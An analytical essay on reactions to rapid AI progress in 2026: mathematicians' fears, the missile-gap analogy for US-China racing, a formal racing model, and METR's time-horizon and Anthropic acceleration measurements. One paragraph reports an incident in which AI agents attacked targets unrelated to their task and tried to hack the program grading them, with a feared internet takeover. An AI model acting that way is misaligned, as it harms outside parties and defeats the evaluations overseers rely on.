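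Faster progress also gives people less time to adjust. Suppose a program is a real competitor as long as its rating is within 400 points of a player's, above or below. AlphaGo gained about 1,700 points between October 2015 and New Year 2017. At that pace, it would have crossed that 800-point range in about seven months. Chess players had much longer. A grandmaster first lost a tournament game to a computer in 1988, and Garry Kasparov could still draw a match with one in 2003. A player who grew up in those years could get used to strong programs before they became unbeatable.

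A student who began a mathematics doctorate in 2023 had little reason to expect a machine to solve her problem before she graduated several years later. AI systems could not reliably add two numbers then, as Litt (2026) recalls in *A beginning for mathematics*. Henry Bradford wrote in the collection that events had moved so fast that mathematicians didn't know how to start working out a response. His greatest worry was that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft.

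People can agree about how fast AI is improving and still feel differently about it. Litt, for example, expected the trend to continue for another year and thought it would force mathematicians to rethink their profession radically. He then wrote a hopeful essay about how universities and journals could use AI to deepen human understanding.

### What the mathematicians have to lose

The threat to livelihoods is realistic and greatest for people without permanent jobs. Tristan Humbert spent the morning after the release rewriting a research plan for his job applications, and Chu had to rewrite a grant proposal due the following week. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, believes the release wiped out the research programmes of many early-career mathematicians. Some mathematicians also feared they had unwittingly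 helped OpenAI by using its tools.

These losses have already happened, so fear of more is about the right thing. Whether it is in proportion is harder to say. Daily Maverick predicts that doctoral programmes will shrink drastically and some departments may disappear, but offers no figures. Universities also pay mathematicians to teach, and someone still has to read the 722 manuscripts. Further news gave them more reason to worry, however. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, and others soon confirmed that its code passed the computer check, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*

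Some of the anger concerned how OpenAI behaved. Henry Wilton compared the release to a tsunami that mathematicians had no time to prepare for, and objected that the company had not disclosed how often its model failed. An association of more than 800 mathematicians called for a boycott. A slower release, with readable papers and credit to earlier work, would have answered much of this criticism without making the model less capable. Revue21's *Maths et IA* also finds some wounded pride in the protests, and mentions the philosopher Günther Anders's "Promethean shame", the embarrassment of people whose own creations surpass them. It adds that mathematicians also fear that the subject they fell in love with as children will never be the same.

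The historian Rutger Bregman (2026) uses these reactions in *Yes, you should panic about AI* as evidence that sceptics have been wrong about what AI can do. This is fair, because mathematicians know how hard the problems were, and many had reason to hope that the solutions were wrong. Their shock is good evidence that the machine has become very capable, at least in mathematics.

The number of problems OpenAI's models have solved is poor evidence of exponential growth, which Bregman also argues for. The models solved one prominent problem in May, ten in the summer and 372 by October, which looks like a doubling every two or three weeks. But the last number depends on how many problems the company posed. The model solved about 9% of 4,000 problems, so if OpenAI had posed 100 similar ones, it would have solved about nine and growth would seem to have stopped.

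Being overtaken at mathematics also doesn't show that AI will harm people in other ways. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI that machines would very soon be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do, and that he wanted to direct more people into AI safety. His worry about being surpassed is justified if machines can prove theorems better than he can. His worry about safety also depends on what else they can do, who controls them and what they are used for, and a proof of the Boone–Higman conjecture is very little evidence about those things.

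## Fear of falling behind a rival

Some people worry less about the machines themselves than about a rival having better ones. In American politics that rival is usually China, and people usually compare the situation to the late 1950s, when many Americans believed the Soviet Union was overtaking them in nuclear missiles. In 1960, 47% of Americans thought the Soviets were ahead in producing missiles and rockets, according to History News Network. They were wrong, but US intelligence agencies did not discover this until 1961.

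### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Two months later, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by mid-1961 at the latest, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), a set of declassified internal papers.

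| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBM force around mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| US agencies, December 1957 | up to 500 missiles |
| Head of Air Force intelligence, November 1959 | 250 missiles, 185 of them on launchers |
| US agencies, February 1960 | 140–200 launchers |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 launchers |
| US agencies, September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| Later historians | 4 missiles |

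The military history site Weapons and Warfare quotes the Air Force's 1959 forecast. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), later published by the State Department, gives both figures for September 1961, and Day gives the final count in *Of myths and missiles*. If that count is right, the February 1960 forecast was 35 to 50 times too high.

Soviet secrecy explains much of the error. US intelligence could not see into Soviet missile factories or search most of the country, so analysts reasoned that missile bases might exist even though they had found no evidence of them. That was sensible when they had looked in so few places, but it also meant that finding nothing did little to lower their estimates. They had much better evidence about the missile, because they could monitor its test flights. The tests went well, so analysts inferred that the Soviets would soon have many of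 these missiles. But Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to build only a few, because the missile was cumbersome, and wait for a smaller model.

Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that wrote the estimates, admitted in a draft of February 1961 that his analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt the threat was so serious that they had to. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that photographs from aircraft and satellites eventually gave them something to count. By September 1961 they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBM bases were most likely. In the previous three months they had positively identified only three bases, all still under construction.

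Worst-case planning made the missile gap look larger. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that the agencies mostly forecast how many missiles the Soviets could build, and people compared this with the number the United States planned to build. This method makes almost anyone look weak. If two bakers can each make 300 loaves a day but plan to make only 100, each can conclude that they are 200 loaves behind the other.

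High estimates of Soviet missile numbers were also useful to several parties. The Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles, usually gave the highest estimates. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son the important thing was that Americans believed it. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap.

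Self-interest doesn't explain everything, however. In the *National Intelligence Estimate* that forecast 140 to 200 launchers, the State Department's head of intelligence also leaned towards the high end, although his department didn't buy missiles. Day says that officials briefed Kennedy before the election. Even an honest briefing might have alarmed him, because that forecast was still the official one on election day, though some historians take the briefing to mean that he knew there was no gap.

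Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no missile gap. According to Reeves's *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, he wrongly thought they couldn't print it. Within months, the administration still won two increases from Congress that together raised the defence budget by more than 15%. *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (Preble, 2004) argues that the administration kept the myth alive to justify them. Military spending rose even though new evidence lowered the intelligence estimates.

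The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) objected that people drew too general a lesson from this. He argued that the United States overestimated Soviet missile numbers for about three years and then underestimated them for much longer. A later estimate published by the State Department gives 205 to 235 Soviet launchers for mid-1964, so the Soviets passed the level forecast for 1961 roughly three years late. Americans who feared a large Soviet missile force were right that one was coming, but they expected it too early and wrongly believed the Soviets were ahead.

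### DeepSeek as a "Sputnik moment"

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that did about as well as OpenAI's best public model on several reasoning tests. The American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". A week after the release, the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

The comparison with Sputnik is also a reason not to overreact. Sputnik was good evidence that Soviet engineers could build powerful rockets, but not that Soviet factories were producing hundreds of missiles. Likewise, R1 was good evidence that Chinese engineers could build a strong model, but it left open whether China was ahead or had enough chips to run such models on a large scale.

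DeepSeek said the final training run for the underlying model cost less than $6 million. Many commentators compared that figure with the entire budgets of American companies, even though it left out earlier research and experiments.

### Measuring the AI gap

Comparing AI models is easier than counting missiles, because researchers can give American and Chinese models the same tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. This estimate compares open and closed models rather than countries, although many of the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

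The gap in test scores between open and closed models is only a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States. American companies also publish open models, and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed. Either country may have better models that it has not released. Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run, which depends on its supply of chips and electricity.

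ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States. Chinese companies save effort by training on the outputs of American models (distillation) and by adopting methods that American companies have already shown to work. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). All these figures could be right, because a country can have a nearly up-to-date model but too few chips to run it for everyone who wants it.

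With exponential growth, a constant lag in time becomes an ever larger difference in ability. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every three months, and one country is six months behind another. When the leader's models can complete 16-hour tasks, the follower's can complete 4-hour tasks, a difference of 12 hours. A year later the figures are 256 and 64 hours, a difference of 192 hours. An official who compares the task lengths will think the leader is pulling away, although the follower is still exactly six months behind.

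### The dispute over slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

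Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and that governments then try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators. Amodei also asked the US government to keep powerful chips and chip-making equipment from China. Beijing called the plan a Cold War script, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

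Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace themselves and promised to admit evaluators too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had voluntarily delayed a model. President Trump opposed new restrictions, and Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that at a summit in November, Trump called the United States the world leader in "superintelligence", his preferred name for AI, and said he would not let anyone "control or stifle" it. In the same speech, he said that AI had "some bad elements" and needed careful management.

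On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He also asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors, except for safety work. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Google, meanwhile, had released four new models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes.

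The American and Chinese governments have started to discuss the dangers while continuing to compete. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed in September to hold regular talks. They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings and share good ways of testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

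Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* reports that a new American rule further restricted China's access to advanced chips on the same day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two leaders were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

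### A race between two teams

Competitors can make AI more dangerous even if none of them wants a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains how with a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

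The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

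Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose full safety, each wins half the time with no risk of disaster, so each has an expected payoff of 1/2. If one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, which adds about 0.01 to its expected payoff. But it now runs a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team lowers its safety, and its rival does the same.

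The teams keep cutting safety until another cut would no longer raise a team's expected payoff. When both are at safety s, a further cut of 0.01 adds about 0.01 × s to a team's expected payoff and subtracts 0.005, so they stop at s = 1/2. Each team still wins half the time, because both have made the same cuts, but half of all races now end in disaster. Each team's expected payoff has fallen from 1/2 to 1/4.

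A team can't fix this by being careful on its own. If it returns to full safety while its rival stays at 1/2, the risk of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%. The careful team then wins one race in eight, and its expected payoff falls to 1/8.

More surprisingly, the risk can rise when the teams know more. Suppose both capabilities are public and one team is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, its rival could win by choosing slightly less than 0.2. The rival would then have almost a 20% chance of success, which is better than certain defeat. To prevent this, the leader lowers its own safety to 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average lead is a third, so with an enmity of 1, as in this example, the average risk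 is two thirds.

The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| Range of capability | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A wider range of capability lowers the risk because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Lower enmity also helps, since teams mind losing less. More competitors usually raise the risk. With five teams instead of two, the 50% in the first row rises to 80%.

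These percentages come from a model with a single finishing line, in which a team without precautions always causes a disaster, so they are not forecasts for AI. One participant in *ai arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that teams need some precautions for their systems to work in the real world at all. A company can't sell an AI assistant that deletes its customers' files, for example, so it would take some precautions even in a fierce race.

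The model also gives teams information only about capability. If they could check each other's safety, they could agree to take full precautions, and each would have an expected payoff of 1/2 instead of 1/4. Amodei's evaluators would do part of this checking.

Knowing more about a rival can also calm a race. A leader that discovers it is far ahead can be more careful, and the United States discovered in 1961 that it was far ahead in missiles. Discovering that a race is close has the opposite effect, and most estimates put American and Chinese AI within months of each other.

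### Two fears with opposite effects

Fear of a rival's AI is a reason to speed up development, unlike fear of AI itself, which is a reason to slow it down. Faster progress strengthens both fears, because it leaves less time to make the machines safe and makes a lead of a few months more valuable. One person can therefore respond to news of progress by calling for a pause, and another can respond to the same news by calling for more spending.

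Amodei has both fears. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises his view that companies should go more slowly for now, but that stopping is neither possible nor desirable because authoritarian states must not get there first. He hopes to protect the American lead by keeping chips from China. But this might also increase enmity between the two countries, and in the model the leader's safety depends on both its lead and the level of enmity. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety stays at 0.5.

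There is a good case that fear of a rival is rational. In the two-team example, cutting safety was the best response for each team, even though both ended up worse off. Real competitors also have reason to distrust promises. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei warns that authoritarian governments might secretly break an agreement. Even Bauschard (2026), a critic of the race story, agrees in *The Race to What?* that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

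Bauschard objects that people assert the danger of a Chinese lead without showing it. They rarely specify which abilities China would lead in, by how much or for how long. They also rarely explain how a slightly better model would produce military dominance when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone who thinks AI might escape human control assumes that the United States would control it. These objections are strong against treating any Chinese lead as a catastrophe. They are weaker against the fear of a large lead in AI that can improve itself, because a small advantage in such AI might quickly grow into a large one.

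ChinaTalk argues that slowing down would reduce the United States' lead less than many people expect. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from. Giving up computing power might also set a company back less than it seems. If each step forward takes ten times as much computing power as the last, a company that gives up half its computing power loses only about 0.3 of a step.

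Fear of a rival can also be self-serving, as it was for some who promoted the missile gap. Keeping chips from China would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, whatever else it achieved. Critics make a similar charge about fear of the technology. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, says that Amodei's rules would let established companies write the law and shut out newcomers. Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market eleven days before the second essay, so its investors have a lot to gain from favourable rules. But postponing a model is unlikely to please investors, and the danger could be large even if Anthropic has a motive to exaggerate it.

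Anthropic may also be helping to create the race it fears. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices to attract staff and customers. The blogger Zvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also pushes its competitors to build more powerful models faster by building them itself to stay influential.

The measured gaps suggest that American AI companies have more reason to fear falling behind one another than the United States has to fear falling behind China. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company delayed by six weeks can lose its place. ChinaTalk estimates that China trails the United States by six to seven months, more than four times as long as that delay, and Google and others would keep working while one company waited.

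## Whether AI progress is exponential

A six-month lead matters more when AI improves quickly, so the cases for racing and for slowing down both depend on the pace of progress. Most people who argue about that pace refer to a chart of time horizons from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, with about 30 staff. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that AI companies compete for the highest score and that investors study the chart for signs that the boom is ending. METR gets most of its funding from private philanthropies. AI companies give it computing credits but no money.

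### How METR computes a time horizon

METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, and times skilled people as they do them. The easiest take a few seconds and the hardest many hours. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of the longer tasks, writing code that matches payments across time zones and currencies. It took experts 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

METR then runs an AI model on the same tasks, and a program checks whether each attempt succeeded. Models usually manage tasks that take people a minute and fail more often as tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to this decline:

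p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The curve is logistic when plotted against the logarithm of t, so going from one minute to two covers the same distance on the horizontal axis as going from one hour to two.

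If a model has a time horizon of one hour and k is 1, its odds of success halve with each doubling of the time a person needs to do the task.

| Time a person needs | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The model with a one-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person an hour and a fifth of those that take 15 minutes, so it cannot do everything a person can do in an hour. It may finish a one-hour task in minutes, although people often take the horizon to mean that the model can work for an hour.

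### Seven years of doublings

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

The figure for GPT-2 comes from Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, and the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's January 2026 table. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures for GPT-3.5, o1 and Claude Opus 4.6. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the last figure, crediting the news site The Information. METR changed its tasks and methods over time, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

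GPT-5 came out 877 days after GPT-4, and its time horizon was 61 times as long. That is 5.9 doublings, so the average doubling time was about 148 days. Lee rounds the two horizons to 4 minutes and 3 hours, which would give a doubling time of 160 days.

METR's estimates of the doubling time are shorter when the measurement starts in a later year. If growth were exponential throughout, the doubling time would be the same whatever the starting year.

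| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original study, from 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| METR's January 2026 update, since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| METR's January 2026 update, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| METR's November 2026 report | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes the change as a rise in annual growth from about threefold before 2024 to about tenfold afterwards. It suggests that the faster pace may not last because of limits on spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. Companies could raise this spending very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but once it is a large part, it can't keep growing faster than the budgets do. The essay therefore forecast that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027.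 The November estimate, which Faisal reports, still works out at tenfold a year, so any slowdown had not clearly begun by then.

### The same progress on two scales

Epoch AI instead combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the score rose from 125.8 to 150, or about 10 points a year. The ECI has no natural zero, so it is meaningless to call this a 19% improvement. A newspaper could still do so without making an arithmetic error, just as another could report that AI had improved 61-fold.

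The ECI is logarithmic by design. Epoch uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places models and benchmarks on one scale, as hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on how far its ability is above or below the benchmark's difficulty. On any one benchmark, each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, as an extra point of Elo rating does in chess. Epoch can even compare models that share no benchmarks, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks they were tested on.

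Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. If the ECI rises by ten points every year, it grows linearly, while the time horizon doubles every six months and so grows exponentially. METR usually plots the time horizon on a logarithmic scale, where this exponential growth also appears as a straight line.

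AI progress is therefore roughly exponential when measured by the time horizon but not when measured by the ECI, even though both describe the same models. Hours are arguably the more natural unit, since an employer pays about twice as much for two hours of work as for one. But a person who can do two one-day tasks can't necessarily do one two-day task.

Each doubling of the time horizon may also take less extra skill than the last. Going from one-minute tasks to one-hour tasks takes many new skills, such as planning and noticing one's own mistakes, but someone who can run a six-month project can probably run a one-year project without learning much more. If the same is true of AI, steady improvement in a model's skills would make its time horizon grow faster than exponentially. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, lists something similar among the possible reasons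 for the recent speed-up.

Both scales can still show whether progress is steady. If it is, the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon both rise in a straight line, and if it speeds up, both lines bend upwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for such a bend by checking how well several curves, including a hyperbolic one, predicted data they had not been fitted to. Progress on three of four measures, including these two, had sped up since 2023.

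Two straight lines fit those three measures best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This suggests that AI moved to a steeper exponential curve rather than a hyperbolic one.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI progress may have sped up again in October 2025. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating how much AI was accelerating the company's research, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November 2026. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment,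 but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's conclusion that the company had made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year". The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks.

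"Twice as fast" here means gaining about twice as many points a year, not that the models became twice as good. If progress went from 10 points a year to 19, Naam's rule would imply that the time horizon's doubling time fell from six months to just over three.

METR's overall judgement was more cautious than the confidence interval. In a passage Zvi quotes, METR thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate from benchmarks varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR suggested that this figure may have been lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's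 publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its competitors.

The most recent evidence comes from three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic published its own estimate, a speed-up of 1.7, with its model Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders who test only public models could therefore have missed part of the acceleration.

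### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power a company uses to train its models, had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but was very uncertain about that figure. One interpretation is that AI contributed 80% of the extra speed. If the speed of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 0.72 of the additional 0.9, and Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 without it. AI would then have made research about 1.6 times as fast.

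In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them. Individual gains also don't produce an equal gain for the company, since a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for an experiment to finish.

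Before METR's study, Todd thought some other causes explained the recent acceleration more plausibly than a feedback loop. One was that Anthropic had built a much larger model, which would bring forward progress that it could not repeat at the same pace. He inferred this from the price of Claude Mythos, which cost about five times as much to use as earlier models. METR also thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but, in METR's view, could not explain why it lasted.

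Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explained much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. A company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

Outsiders cannot check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. This is a reasonable justification if the danger is real, but the redactions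 would also hide any weakness in the evidence.

According to Zvi, METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration and changed their minds after seeing the data, which is one reason to trust their judgement. The study led many forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner. But METR acknowledged that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together.

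The finding matters for Anthropic's safety rules. Rodriguez says the company has promised stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development once AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

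Growth could become hyperbolic if AI sped up AI research in a feedback loop, but a single speed-up isn't enough to establish that. If AI made research 1.6 times as fast and then sped it up no further, progress would continue along a steeper exponential curve. METR saw no serious shortage of computing power, data or new ideas that would stop progress within 12 months. But it had changed its view of these obstacles several times during the study and was not confident in its answer.

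### Problems with the time horizon

METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few were left to show where it would fail. Lee also quotes METR's David Rein, who insisted that METR meant it when it called the measurement "extremely noisy".

The table shows how much this uncertainty matters for the long-term trend and for the half-year after GPT-5. The long-term trend is calculated using a time horizon of two seconds for GPT-2.

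| True horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Average doubling time since GPT-2 | Average doubling time since GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 6.4 months | 12 months |
| 12 hours | 5.8 months | 3.4 months |
| 66 hours | 5.0 months | 1.4 months |

An error of one or two doublings hardly changes the estimated long-term rate, because there have been 14 doublings since GPT-2. But over six months, the same error can make slow progress indistinguishable from explosive growth. The measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 that some people took as proof of a sudden acceleration was therefore too imprecise to show one.

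METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The human times for the longest new tasks are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR presumably estimated them because timing several experts on a month-long task would take months and cost a lot. But if people overestimate how long tasks take, and do so more for long tasks than short ones, the time horizon will seem to grow faster than it does.

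Another objection is that half of all attempts fail at the 50% horizon, which is far too many for most jobs. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. Naam gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with METR's May estimate of at least 16 hours at 50%. If the odds of success halve whenever tasks double in length, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes.

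But the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate, as Witkin acknowledges in *Against the METR graph*. A stricter standard lowers the line without making it less steep, so it delays the date when AI can do a job reliably but doesn't show that progress is slower. This holds only while k stays about the same. If models improve on long tasks but keep making careless errors on short ones, the 80% horizon can stall while the 50% horizon grows.

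Marcus thinks the time a task takes people is a strange measure of its difficulty. He has a point, because some tasks take people a long time but are easy for a machine. Multiplying a thousand pairs of large numbers would take a person days, but nobody would say a pocket calculator has a time horizon of days. Witkin adds that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. Naam says specialists might finish some tasks ten times as fast as METR's testers.

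If METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are all ten times too long, every time horizon is also ten times too long, but the doubling time is still correct. At one doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach each level of ability about a year later than the chart shows. A stronger objection is that AI may improve fastest on work that is slow for people but not difficult, such as the long arithmetic a calculator does. In that case, the doubling time would be misleading too.

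METR also chose tasks that a program can score. Witkin lists other differences from real work that METR has acknowledged. The tasks involve no other people or AI agents, few require the model to use a limited resource efficiently, and very few punish mistakes. METR rated the messiness of its original longer tasks on a scale from 0 to 16. The tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Second Thoughts notes that the results were similar for tidier and messier tasks, but this comparison included no task as messy as writing a good paper.

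Reinforcement learning also works best when a program can check the answer, so companies train their models most effectively on the kind of work METR tests. Progress on the chart may therefore be faster than progress on other work. METR's new tests included some tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models judged philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

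### Real work at OpenAI and Google

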